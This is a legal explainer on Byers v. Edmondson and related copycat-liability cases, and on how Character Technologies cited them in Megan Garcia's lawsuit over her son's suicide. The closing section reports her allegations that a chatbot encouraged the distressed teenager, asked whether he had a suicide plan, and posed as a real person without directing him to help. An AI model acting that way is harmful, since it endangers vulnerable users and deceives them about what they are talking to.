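# Byers v. Edmondson and the use of media-liability precedents in lawsuits over AI chatbots

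## What did the Natural Born Killers lawsuit claim, and why did it fail?

*Byers v. Edmondson* was a Louisiana lawsuit over *Natural Born Killers*, a 1994 film in which a young couple murder some fifty people and become celebrities. Patsy Byers, a store clerk, sued the director, Oliver Stone, and companies of the Time Warner group after she was shot by a young woman who had repeatedly watched the film. The claims against the film-makers failed because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the film. Makers of AI chatbots now rely on the line of rulings that includes this case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people converse with chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who used the app, died by suicide in 2024. The company filed the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits, according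 to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In the motion, dated January 24, 2025, and quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company conceded that chatbots are new but called the principles requiring dismissal "long settled". It argued that the First Amendment bars the suit just as it has barred similar claims against other media for decades, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free-speech organisation that supported the company's request for an early appeal. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the court had so far rejected this defence.

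### The legal terms

Negligence is a tort, a wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages. A negligence claim requires that the defendant had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others, and a judge decides whether that duty existed. In *Byers v. Edmondson* (1998), the Louisiana Court of Appeal restated the state's rule that nobody has a duty to protect another person from a stranger's crime unless a special relationship creates one. This rule is an obstacle for anyone who sues a film-maker over a viewer's crime, even before the court considers free speech.

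Defendants have two chances to end a case without a trial. The first is a motion to dismiss, which comes at the start and which the judge decides as if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. In Louisiana's version, the "exception of no cause of action", the parties normally may not bring evidence, and judges resolve doubts in the plaintiff's favour. The second is summary judgment, a ruling that one side must win as a matter of law. It comes after discovery, in which the two sides gather evidence by demanding documents and questioning witnesses under oath. Byers survived the exception but lost on summary judgment.

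The First Amendment restrains government, but it can also apply to lawsuits between private parties, because a court that orders a speaker to pay damages is using state power. The Louisiana judges cited a 1964 US Supreme Court decision in pointing out that the fear of damages may inhibit speech more than the fear of prosecution does. Some speech is still unprotected, and the unprotected category that mattered most to Byers was incitement.

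The modern test for incitement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform. He had said at a filmed rally that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. The Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may not forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The Court distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is right from preparing a group to commit it.

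Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) showed how much the word "imminent" matters. Police were clearing a street after an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly that the protesters would take the street "later" or "again"; witnesses disagreed about which word he used. The Indiana courts convicted him of disorderly conduct, finding that his words were intended to cause further lawlessness and likely to do so. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Hess had at worst advocated illegal action at some indefinite future time and had not addressed any particular person or group. It held that a "tendency to lead to violence" could not justify punishing his words. Three justices dissented. Justice Rehnquist thought that a loud remark to a crowd could well be a call for more or less immediate action, and objected that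 the majority had just read the evidence differently from the lower courts.

Both decisions concerned criminal convictions for words spoken at real gatherings. Applying them to a claim for damages over a feature film extended them, but Byers's lawyers did not object. They argued that the film met the test.

### The shooting and the claim

Sarah Edmondson and Benjamin Darrus spent a night in early March 1995 at Edmondson's family cabin in Oklahoma, where they watched *Natural Born Killers*. The next day they left for Memphis, Tennessee, planning to see a Grateful Dead concert. According to Kunich's *Natural Born Copycat Killers and the Law of Shock Torts*, both were 18, they played the videotape repeatedly at the cabin while taking LSD, and they left with a revolver that belonged to Edmondson's father. On March 7 Darrus shot and killed William Savage during a robbery in Mississippi. On March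 8 Edmondson shot Byers during a robbery at the convenience store where Byers worked in Ponchatoula, Louisiana. The wound left Byers paraplegic.

The best evidence that the film played a part came from Edmondson, who signed an affidavit after the litigation began. The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Byers v. Edmondson* (2002) reproduces it in a footnote. Edmondson swore that she and Darrus had watched the film several times in the two weeks before the robberies, that they would not have taken a gun otherwise, and that Darrus had called her "his Mallory", after the film's heroine. She said the film had numbed them to the effects of violence and made them want to experience it. But she also swore that they would never have left Oklahoma without LSD, and described the film as one of several elements in "a dangerous chemistry with roots in very bad choices". Edmondson was a defendant in the same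 lawsuit and had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. Even if everything in the affidavit is true, it is evidence only of what the film did to two viewers. The lawsuit failed for lack of evidence about what Stone or the studio wanted viewers to do, and the affidavit contains none.

Byers died while the first appeal was pending, and the estate continued the claim. Kunich gives the cause as cancer, in 1997, and the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Declines to Bar Movie Lawsuit* also reports cancer. LDRC's *MediaLawLetter June 2002* (2002), a newsletter for media-defence lawyers, mentions complications that the family attributed to the shooting. UPI (2002) wrongly reported that Edmondson "shot and killed" Byers, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge dismisses 'Natural Born Killers' incitement case* (2001) made the same error in different words. The committee's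 own magazine correctly gave the cause as cancer a few weeks later.

Byers's claim against the film-makers changed during the case. Byers first sued only Edmondson and Darrus, on July 26, 1995, then added Edmondson's parents, several insurers, Stone and the film companies in March 1996. The new petition alleged, in the terms of a negligence claim, that the film-makers "knew or should have known" that the film would inspire such crimes, and that it glorified killers by treating them as celebrities. On September 25, 1996, the film-makers filed an exception of no cause of action. They argued that they had no duty to ensure that no viewer imitated a fictional film, and that the First Amendment would forbid such a duty anyway.

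On December 9, a week before the hearing, Byers's lawyers amended the petition again. It now alleged that the film-makers "knew, intended, were substantially certain, or should have known" that the film would incite people like Edmondson and Darrus to begin crime sprees shortly after repeated viewings. The amendment also alleged that the film contained subliminal images, but counsel later dropped that claim because Byers's own expert could not find any. The allegation of intent remained and allowed the suit to continue for more than four years.

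### Why the suit survived in 1998

The trial judge, Robert H. Morrison, held that Louisiana law recognised no such claim, and on January 23, 1997 he signed a judgment dismissing the suit against the film-makers. Byers appealed, and on May 15, 1998 the Louisiana Court of Appeal reversed that judgment.

The appeal judges first considered whether the film-makers owed Byers a duty of care. They agreed that no special relationship obliged the film-makers to protect Byers from criminals. But Byers had accused them of releasing violent imagery intending viewers to imitate it. If that were true, the judges reasoned, harm to someone like Byers would be foreseeable and the film-makers would owe a duty. They drew on *Weirum v. RKO*, a California ruling against a radio station whose contest had sent listeners racing along the roads.

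The First Amendment defence initially failed for the same reason. The judges had to accept the allegation of intent as true, and on that basis they classed the film as incitement, which the First Amendment does not protect. They did not separately address whether the film was likely to produce imminent crime, although the *Brandenburg* test requires both intent and likelihood.

The judges of the Louisiana Court of Appeal had not seen the film. Byers's lawyers had attached a videotape to a request for a new trial, but the judges declined to consider it because nobody had introduced it at the hearing on the exception. They acknowledged that courts had usually rejected such claims in the many cases the film-makers cited, but mostly at summary judgment or trial, once the parties had been able to gather evidence. They distinguished two cases decided before that stage, because the plaintiffs in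 *Zamora v. CBS* had not alleged intent, and the court in *McCollum v. CBS*, a case about a song, had all the lyrics in front of it.

The ruling revived the lawsuit on narrow grounds. Citing *Rice v. Paladin*, in which a federal appeals court had let a suit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, the judges agreed that a publisher is not liable merely because it foresees, or even knows, that someone may misuse the work for a crime. This ruled out liability based on what the film-makers "should have known", the core of the original claim. The plaintiffs could still try to prove actual intent, but the judges warned that proof of it in such cases would be "remote and even rare". They also expressly left the film-makers free to raise the First Amendment again after discovery. One of the three judges, Fitzsimmons, added that the US Supreme Court had never squarely considered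 violence "in this format and intensity", and that a product that inflicts suffering with the goal of emulation should not escape liability.

The Louisiana Supreme Court refused to hear the film-makers' appeal on October 9, 1998, and the US Supreme Court refused without comment on March 8, 1999. In their petition to the US Supreme Court, the film-makers had argued that they should not have to pay for litigation over a far-fetched allegation about a director's state of mind, and that the ruling encouraged suits against artists whenever a crime resembled a work of art. Their complaint had merit, because under the 1998 reasoning a plaintiff who merely alleges intent can obtain years of discovery, however slim the chance of proving it. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that they should have the chance to build a case, and dismissing all such suits at the pleading stage would protect the rare publisher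 who does intend to cause crimes.

### Summary judgment and the 2002 appeal

Discovery took two years and included a deposition of Stone. On March 12, 2001, Judge Morrison granted the filmmakers summary judgment. Morrison ruled that the plaintiffs had no proof that Stone or Warner Bros. intended to incite violence, according to The News Media & The Law's *Incitement lawsuit against Stone, “Natural Born Killers” dismissed* (2001). Time Warner's lawyer, Walter Dellinger, stressed that the viewing and the shooting were "three days, five states and 500 miles" apart. *Film Suit Dismissed*, an insurance-trade report, adds that Morrison also held that the film's content was protected. The claims against Edmondson, Darrus and the parents' insurer continued.

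The plaintiffs appealed again, and on June 5, 2002, the Louisiana Court of Appeal affirmed. Judge Carter, who had written the 1998 opinion, also wrote this one. This time the film was in the record, with an affidavit from Stone that the copy matched the version released to the public. The judges explained that whether speech has constitutional protection is a question of law, so they could decide it themselves by watching the film.

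As in 1998, the judges applied a two-part incitement test: the speech must be directed or intended toward producing imminent lawless conduct, and it must be likely to produce it. They described the film, which follows Mickey and Mallory Knox as they kill Mallory's abusive parents, go on a killing spree, and escape from prison during a riot set off by Mickey's interview with a tabloid journalist. The media turn the couple into cultural icons. The film switches between colour and black and white, and uses distorted faces, sitcom laugh tracks, cartoon clips and slow motion. The judges said such techniques placed it "in the realm of fantasy", and declined to interpret it any further. They conceded that a viewer could fairly take the film as glorifying violence, but found that this did not amount to incitement.

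Drawing on language from earlier cases, the judges found that the film did not exhort or solicit viewers to commit crimes, command them to do any concrete act immediately or at a specific time, or otherwise urge them toward imminent lawlessness. They also found that it did not promote crime in the concrete terms that had defeated the First Amendment defense of the contract-killing manual in *Rice*.

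Edmondson's affidavit could not establish incitement. The Louisiana Court of Appeal accepted that the pair "may very well have been inspired" to imitate Mickey and Mallory, but it relied on *Hess*, under which speech does not lose protection merely because it tends to lead to violence. The same reasoning would apply to Kunich's list of more than a dozen other murders allegedly linked to the film. The list might help show that the film was likely to have imitators somewhere, at some time, but it would not make the film a call to act now.

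Byers's lawyers also argued that such senseless violence is obscene and therefore has no First Amendment protection. The judges briefly dismissed this argument. The U.S. Supreme Court's definition of obscenity concerns sexual conduct, the plaintiffs did not claim that the film met it, and the Louisiana Supreme Court had already ruled in 1977 that violence does not count as obscenity. The opinion ends with a justification from *Herceg v. Hustler*, a federal appeals ruling, that speech is protected despite the harm it can do because the benefits of an open exchange of ideas are believed to outweigh that harm. On October 4, 2002, the Louisiana Supreme Court refused to review the case, which ended the claims against the filmmakers.

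### Two different grounds for the same result

Judge Morrison and the appeal judges both ruled for the film-makers, but they treated intent differently. Morrison found that two years of searching had produced no proof that Stone or the studio wanted viewers to commit crimes. Under that reasoning, another plaintiff with an incriminating memorandum might do better. The appeal judges held that such proof would not help, because the film itself was not incitement and the film-makers' intent was therefore "not material". They remarked in a footnote that the speech itself had been the paramount consideration in all the case law. The LDRC's summary lists the lack of direct evidence of intent among the reasons for the decision, but the opinion does not rely on it.

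Kunich's article opens by quoting Stone as saying that the most pacifistic people in the world came out of the film wanting to kill somebody. Under Morrison's approach, a plaintiff could at least offer this remark as evidence, though it shows that Stone was aware of the film's effect more than that he intended it. The appeal court's approach makes the remark irrelevant, like any private admission, unless the film itself urges viewers to act.

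The 2002 reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the 1998 reasoning. If content decides the matter, and judges can assess content by watching a film, then the inquiry into Stone's intentions was unnecessary, and the defendants paid for it only because the tape was not in evidence at the first hearing. The two opinions are procedurally consistent, since each time the court decided the question it could decide at that stage. In substance, though, the 2002 opinion removed most of the help that the 1998 opinion had seemed to give plaintiffs.

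Kunich, a law professor writing before the final appeal, argued that the *Brandenburg* test does not belong in suits over violent entertainment. He proposed a new tort for violence causally linked to shockingly violent works that appear, on their face, calculated to appeal to people with an appetite for killing. The Louisiana judges kept to *Brandenburg*, but under Kunich's rule Byers would not have needed to show a call to action in the film or prove Stone's purpose. Kunich admits that his definition does not precisely separate such works from serious work about violence. *Natural Born Killers* would be hard to classify under it, since Stone defended the film as a satire on violence and the media.

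### The weight of the decision

The Louisiana Court of Appeal is a state intermediate court, and its rulings do not bind any court hearing the chatbot suits. *Byers* is only persuasive authority there, which means that judges, including the federal judge in Florida who has Garcia's case, may follow it if they find its reasoning convincing. In 1998, both sides in *Byers* acknowledged that other courts' rulings on duty were likewise only persuasive in Louisiana.

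The higher courts' refusals to review the case add nothing to the ruling's authority, because a supreme court that declines to hear a case leaves the judgment standing without endorsing its reasoning. The US Supreme Court's refusal in 1999 also concerned the ruling in Byers's favour. But *Brandenburg* and *Hess* are US Supreme Court decisions on the Constitution, so they bind every American court. A chatbot maker that cites *Byers* offers an example of how three judges applied the test from those decisions to a finished, fictional film that was the same for every viewer and that the judges could watch for themselves.

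## When have courts held publishers or broadcasters liable for what their audience did?

Defendants have won nearly all of the many copycat cases like *Byers*, in which plaintiffs claim that someone did harm by imitating what a film, song, book, broadcast or game showed. In *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*, Hauprich surveyed these rulings and found that most ended at summary judgment. Some judges held that the First Amendment protected the work, while others held that the plaintiff had no valid negligence claim and so never reached the question of free speech. A chatbot maker that loses the free speech argument may therefore still win by showing that it had no duty of care.

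### Speech that was not incitement

*Olivia N. v. NBC* concerned *Born Innocent*, a television drama about a girl in a state-run home that NBC showed on September 10, 1974. In one scene, other girls sexually assault her. Four days after the broadcast, minors who had watched and discussed the scene attacked a nine-year-old girl in a similar way on a San Francisco beach. The victim's lawyers offered to show that NBC knew of research on children and violence, and that it had broadcast the film without a proper warning to get the largest possible audience. But her lawyer told the jury in his opening statement that he would try to prove only negligence and recklessness, not incitement, and the judge then ended the trial.

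The California Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (Christian, 1981). It held that incitement was the proper test and that liability for negligence would make networks censor themselves. The girl's lawyers had proposed a special rule for fiction, but the court thought the line between fiction and fact was too blurred. If negligence were enough, a station could also be liable when a child copied something from the news.

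A federal court in Florida had dismissed a much vaguer claim in *Zamora v. CBS* (1979). After a boy killed his 83-year-old neighbour, he and his parents sued the three national networks, alleging that television had addicted him to violence and desensitised him to it. According to Hauprich, the court objected that the complaint identified neither an inflammatory programme nor a call to action.

In 1979, a 13-year-old boy died, apparently while imitating a stunt from *The Tonight Show*, although the stuntman had warned on air that it was not something to try. His parents sought $10 million, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court affirmed summary judgment for the broadcasters. In *DeFilippo v. National Broadcasting Co., Inc*, Murray (1982) gave two reasons that recur in later cases. The boy was the only viewer known to have copied the stunt, and if one child's reaction could create liability, broadcasters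 would remove anything that anyone might imitate. That would also infringe the audience's First Amendment right to receive speech, which Murray ranked above the broadcasters' own First Amendment rights.

*Yakubowicz v. Paramount* arose from a killing by a youth who had seen *The Warriors*, a 1979 film about street gangs. According to Kunich, so much violence followed screenings that Paramount cancelled its advertising and offered to release cinemas from their contracts to show the film. That history might help prove that violence was foreseeable, but the film did not urge anyone to commit it, and in 1989 Massachusetts's highest court upheld summary judgment for the studio.

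In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a Texas state trooper sued over an album by the rapper Tupac Shakur. The man who shot the trooper during a traffic stop had been listening to the album, and blamed it at his trial to try to avoid a death sentence. The federal judge called the album "disgusting and offensive" but granted summary judgment to the defendants. The judge reasoned that Shakur at most intended to cause violence some time after listeners had thought about his message, so the violence would not be imminent. The judge also found it more likely that the killer, a gang member in a stolen car, shot the trooper to escape arrest.

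The plaintiffs in *Herceg v. Hustler* got further than any of these because they won a jury verdict. A 14-year-old boy had died after reading a magazine article about a dangerous sexual practice. The jury found that the article had incited him, and awarded $169,000 to his mother and $13,000 to the friend who found him. A federal appeals court reversed the verdict. Rubin (1987), in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.*, accepted that the boy had read the article immediately beforehand, but found that no fair reading could make it advocacy of the practice, let alone incitement. The article warned readers of the danger at least ten times. Rubin also doubted that the incitement test, which grew out of concern about speakers and crowds, suited a magazine article, but he did not conclude that a weaker test should replace it.

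### McCollum v. CBS

The case closest to Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies was brought by the family of John McCollum, a 19-year-old with serious emotional problems who died by suicide in October 1984 while listening to records by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne. The family alleged that Osbourne and the record company CBS had sought an audience that included troubled adolescents, and knew how susceptible such listeners were. They claimed that Osbourne had a "special relationship" with his fans because he sang about himself and addressed the listener as "you", which could make a listener feel that Osbourne was speaking to him personally. They also alleged that one song, "Suicide Solution", presented suicide as the only way out and contained barely intelligible lyrics that encouraged it.

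The trial judge dismissed the suit at the pleading stage, after giving the family a chance to amend their complaint. On appeal, Croskey (1988) adapted the incitement test to suicide in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc*. The family would have to show that Osbourne intended his music to bring about the imminent suicide of listeners, and that it was likely to do so. Croskey found neither. The lyrics did not order anyone to act at any particular time, and McCollum was not listening to "Suicide Solution" when he died. Croskey added that reasonable people understand lyrics as figurative. Even if the song did express the view that suicide is an acceptable response to an unendurable life, Osbourne was free to advocate it.

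The family would have lost even without the First Amendment. Croskey held that the defendants owed McCollum no duty of care, because his death was not a reasonably foreseeable result of music recorded years earlier. The defendants had engaged in no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". This part of the reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot, which generates its replies to one user during the conversation.

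Croskey also rejected a claim based on California's law against assisting suicide. He read the law as requiring specific intent that the person die and direct participation in the events leading to the death. Distributing records to the public, even knowing that some listeners were fragile, met neither requirement. He approved of the early dismissal because long litigation can itself discourage speech.

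Two Georgia families brought similar suits against Osbourne. In one, *Waller v. Osbourne*, the parents alleged that the song contained a subliminal message, but the judge found none and granted summary judgment. In October 1992 the US Supreme Court declined without comment to revive either suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992).

### Ideas that were not products, and harm that was not foreseeable

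Plaintiffs can avoid some of these difficulties by suing under product liability, which in some forms requires no proof of carelessness. The novelist John Grisham, a former trial lawyer, argued for this approach in 1996. He had known William Savage, the man Darrus killed in Mississippi. Grisham argued that a studio designs, manufactures and sells a film for profit, so the law should treat the film like any other product and make the studio pay if a defect injures someone. In a passage quoted in the Freedom Forum's *When Publishers Are Responsible for Harm*, he predicted that one large verdict against someone like Oliver Stone would be enough to change Hollywood.

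The courts had already rejected this theory in a case where the defect was much easier to identify. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to think were safe. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed summary judgment for the publisher. It reasoned that the physical book is a product but the ideas and expression in it are not. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what its authors write. The judges left room for an exception for aeronautical charts, which other courts had classed as products, because they thought such a chart was more like a compass than a book. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be another exception. That remark was not necessary to the decision, but it helps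 anyone arguing that a chatbot is a product.

In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed her son's suicide on the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons and sued its maker. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, affirmed summary judgment for the maker under ordinary negligence law and did not decide the constitutional question. The court held that the maker had no duty to keep the game from fragile players whose reactions it could not foresee.

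The same court decided *James v. Meow Media* in 2002. In December 1997, 14-year-old Michael Carneal shot and killed three students at his Kentucky school. Their parents sued the makers of violent video games and of the film *The Basketball Diaries*, along with some website operators. Kunich reports that Jack Thompson, a Miami lawyer, argued that the games had trained Carneal to kill, since all eight of his shots hit someone although he had never fired a real handgun before. The Sixth Circuit affirmed dismissal at the pleading stage. It held that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen that a player would murder his classmates, and that the ideas and images that had supposedly influenced him were not products.

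In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother sued the maker of *Mortal Kombat* after a friend fatally stabbed her 13-year-old son. She stressed that the game was interactive. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the suit, finding that the game did not direct or incite violence and that her complaint was about its content, which was not a product.

Proof of causation alone would not have won these cases, though Grisham believed that a plaintiff could prove a direct causal link between *Natural Born Killers* and Savage's death. In *Herceg* the appeals court accepted that the boy had acted on the article and still ruled for the magazine. The mushroom guide's publisher also won, even though readers had used the book for its intended purpose. Holding publishers liable without fault would make them responsible for every reader's use of every idea they published. A manufacturer can test a car's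 brakes before selling it, but a film studio has no comparable way to find out how its film will affect the most impressionable viewer.

### The radio contest

*Weirum v. RKO General* is the clearest victory for a plaintiff, because a jury awarded damages and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld them. In July 1970 KHJ, a Los Angeles radio station with 48 percent of the area's teenage audience, sent a disc jockey called The Real Don Steele around the city in a conspicuous red car. The station announced where he was heading, and the first listener to reach him and meet some condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two drivers aged 17 and 19 arrived too late at one stop and followed Steele towards the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the centre divider, where it overturned and killed its driver. The 17-year-old told a police officer about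 the accident, then caught up with Steele and collected a prize.

The dead man's family won $300,000 from the station and the 19-year-old driver. The station appealed, arguing that it had no duty to control what strangers did. Mosk (1975), in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.*, answered that this rule protects people who fail to prevent a danger, not those who create one. The station had repeatedly invited listeners to race on public roads, and Steele had noticed cars following him from stop to stop. The station could also have entertained listeners with a safer contest. Mosk gave the free-speech defence only a few lines, writing that the First Amendment does not allow a person to inflict physical injury merely because he does it "by word, rather than act".

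Read literally, that sentence would have decided most copycat cases for the plaintiffs, and their lawyers cited it often, but later judges limited it to the facts of the case. Christian distinguished listeners whom a station had urged to act dangerously from viewers who merely "acted on the stimulus" of a film. Croskey suggested that the contest was a kind of incitement. Rubin complained that the opinion gave no guidance for distinguishing dangerous ideas that deserve protection from unprotected speech, and suggested that a station's promotional announcements might deserve less protection anyway. *Weirum* is still important because the family did not have to prove that the station wanted anyone hurt. Foreseeable harm was enough when the station was urging its listeners, live, to do a particular thing.

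### The manual for contract killers

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* concerned *Hit Man*, a book that the Colorado mail-order publisher Paladin Press advertised in its catalogue. James Perry ordered a copy in January 1992. In March 1993 he killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry, hoping to inherit Trevor's trust fund of about $2 million. Perry followed several of the book's instructions, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

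Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment barred the suit whatever the facts were. For the purposes of its motion, it therefore stipulated, or agreed to treat as true, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. It reserved the right to contest these facts later. The trial judge granted Paladin summary judgment, reasoning that the book taught murder but did not incite it.

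The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). It held that *Brandenburg* protects advocacy and abstract teaching, but not practical help with a crime. People commit many crimes with words, such as conspiracy or advising others to file false tax returns, and courts do not ask in those cases whether the crime was imminent. The judges saw no reason to treat a claim for damages differently, at least where the defendant had the specific purpose of assisting the crime.

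Paladin and its supporters, including major networks, newspapers and publishers, warned that broadcasters and film-makers would now be liable whenever someone imitated what they had shown. The judges disagreed, reasoning that copycats misuse a work, whereas Perry had used *Hit Man* exactly as Paladin admitted intending. They said other publishers would almost never make such an admission, and a jury could not infer a criminal purpose from an ordinary film, book or song because its legitimate purpose would be obvious. They also said news reporting could never create this kind of liability. Their decision did not cover instructions for activities that can be lawful.

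The US Supreme Court declined to stop the suit in April 1998 (Publishers Weekly, 1998), and the parties settled in May 1999, days before the trial. Paladin withdrew the book, and its insurer paid around $5 million, according to rumours reported in Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999). Paladin's editorial director said that the insurer chose to settle because it would cost less than a trial and appeals. Lee Levine, a lawyer for Paladin, instead attributed the settlement to public anger after the Columbine school shooting the month before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of ‘Hit Man’ Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*. No court found Paladin liable, although both outlets described the case as the first in which an American publisher was liable for a reader's crime. The Fourth Circuit decided only that the suit could go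 to trial, where Paladin could have contested its intent.

### What the successful plaintiffs could show

The families in *Weirum* and *Rice* could each point to conduct by the defendant that was missing from the copycat cases. In *Weirum*, KHJ directly urged its listeners to do a specific thing at once, so the family did not have to prove that the station intended harm. Paladin, the publisher in *Rice*, gave instructions for a crime and conceded that it meant to help criminals, so the families did not have to prove imminence. A plaintiff cannot make either argument about a film, song or game that merely shows violence or despair to an audience of strangers.

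Advertisements complicate this division. Two families sued *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries, after people hired killers through its classified ads. According to the Freedom Forum, one federal appeals court ruled for the magazine in 1989 because an advertisement by former Marines seeking "high risk assignments" did not make a murder foreseeable. In 1992 another ruled against it over an advertisement headed "Gun for hire", holding that the magazine should not have published an advertisement that posed such a substantial risk. The magazine had not urged anyone to kill, and the ruling did not depend on whether it wanted to help a killer. But the advertisement was commercial speech, and its wording made the offer fairly clear.

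In December 1996 the Rhode Island Supreme Court, which had decided *DeFilippo*, voted 4–1 to revive a widow's suit claiming that a television reporter's actions had led to her husband's suicide. The reporter had called the husband while he was in crisis, whereas *DeFilippo* involved a *Tonight Show* broadcast to millions of viewers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court reinstates negligence suit over suicide call* (1997) reports that the judges left the question of negligence to a jury.

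### Victims without a remedy

These strict rules leave many injured people with little hope of compensation. They can sue their attacker, but a teenager or a prisoner is unlikely to have much money. When someone dies imitating a work, there may be nobody to sue except its publisher or broadcaster.

Judge Edith Jones made the critics' case in a separate opinion in *Herceg*. She agreed that the verdict had to be reversed for procedural reasons, but objected to reasoning that seemed to stop any state from making pornographers pay for deaths they directly cause. She pointed out that American law allows damages for a ruined reputation, and that the US Supreme Court had recently upheld an award over a careless, false credit report. She saw no reason to give a child's life less protection. She also argued that damages are not a ban, and that publishers can insure against them much as manufacturers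 insure against failure-to-warn claims.

Rubin answered that juries would punish ideas they disliked. If *Hustler* had to pay, an article about crack cocaine or hang-gliding could just as easily lead to liability. Jones replied that drawing such lines is a judge's job, and that this case was not a hard one. Other judges worried more about the public than the publisher. Christian feared that adults would be left with only what is fit for children, and Croskey feared that only inoffensive music would remain.

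None of these judges measured the effect they feared, and Jones noted that the *Hustler* article had led to only one lawsuit. But the end of *Rice* suggests that a single suit can have that effect. The suit took a book off the market without reaching a verdict. When Publishers Weekly asked whether the settlement would affect the other manuals on Paladin's list, the company said it was studying the question.

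## How were these cases used in the Character.AI lawsuit, and what did the judge decide?

Character Technologies relied on the copycat cases to argue that the First Amendment barred Megan Garcia's lawsuit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the suit go ahead because the company had not shown that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed Conway's decision.

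### What Garcia alleged

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) takes its account of Sewell Setzer's death from Garcia's complaint, whose allegations Conway had to treat as true. Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly to chatbots that imitated characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months. He left his basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media.

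On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen that he would come home to her. It asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it answered, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he took his own life.

That reply does not mention suicide, so Garcia also relied on earlier conversations. She alleged that a chatbot had asked Setzer whether he "had a plan" for suicide, according to Bloomberg Government. She testified that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who could help. Her lawyers later cited another message from his last minutes as powerful evidence that the app had caused his death. The message's contents are not public. Garcia testified that she had not seen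 her son's final words because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

Garcia also blamed the way the company had built and sold the app. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing safety and fairness policies. Character.AI's app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Garcia alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, and that its characters typed hesitations such as "Uhm" and often insisted they were real people. She sued the company, both founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and later rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

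### How the company used the earlier cases

Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, describes three main arguments in the company's motion to dismiss. First, the company argued that courts had consistently applied the First Amendment to dismiss negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide or killing. The company added that courts had done so "on the pleadings", before any evidence was gathered. *McCollum*, the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song, ended that way, but most of the cases ended later, at summary judgment.

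Second, the company argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She wanted a court order that would change how the chatbots talk to everyone. Calvert notes that this argument lets a judge avoid deciding whether the speaker is the chatbot or its makers. Third, the company argued that product liability law does not apply to Character.AI, because the app is a service and the ideas it conveys are intangible.

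The argument drew on the same line of rulings as *Byers*, but *Byers* itself played no visible part in the dispute. Conway did not cite it, and neither did two amicus briefs (written arguments from organisations that were not parties to the case) supporting the company's later request for an appeal. FIRE (2025) cited *Zamora*, *Davidson* and *Olivia N.* instead, while the Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) cited no copycat cases. Published accounts of the company's motion and reply do not mention *Byers*, though they do not list every case the company cited.

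### Garcia's answer

Garcia's lawyers replied that the copycat cases protected human expression and that this case involved none. They called the chatbot's outputs "probabilistic computations", according to Law360. They argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's right, and that none of the defendants claimed the words as their own. They also argued that even if the outputs were speech, the First Amendment would not protect speech that furthers harmful conduct.

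They also cited a 1983 appeals ruling about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had challenged a city's demand that they buy a business licence. The judges refused to consider the cat's free-speech rights because a cat is not a person. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) quotes the company's reply that the passage was "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote" and did not concern listeners' rights. The company was right about listeners' rights, because a person who wanted to hear Blackie might have had a claim even if the cat had none.

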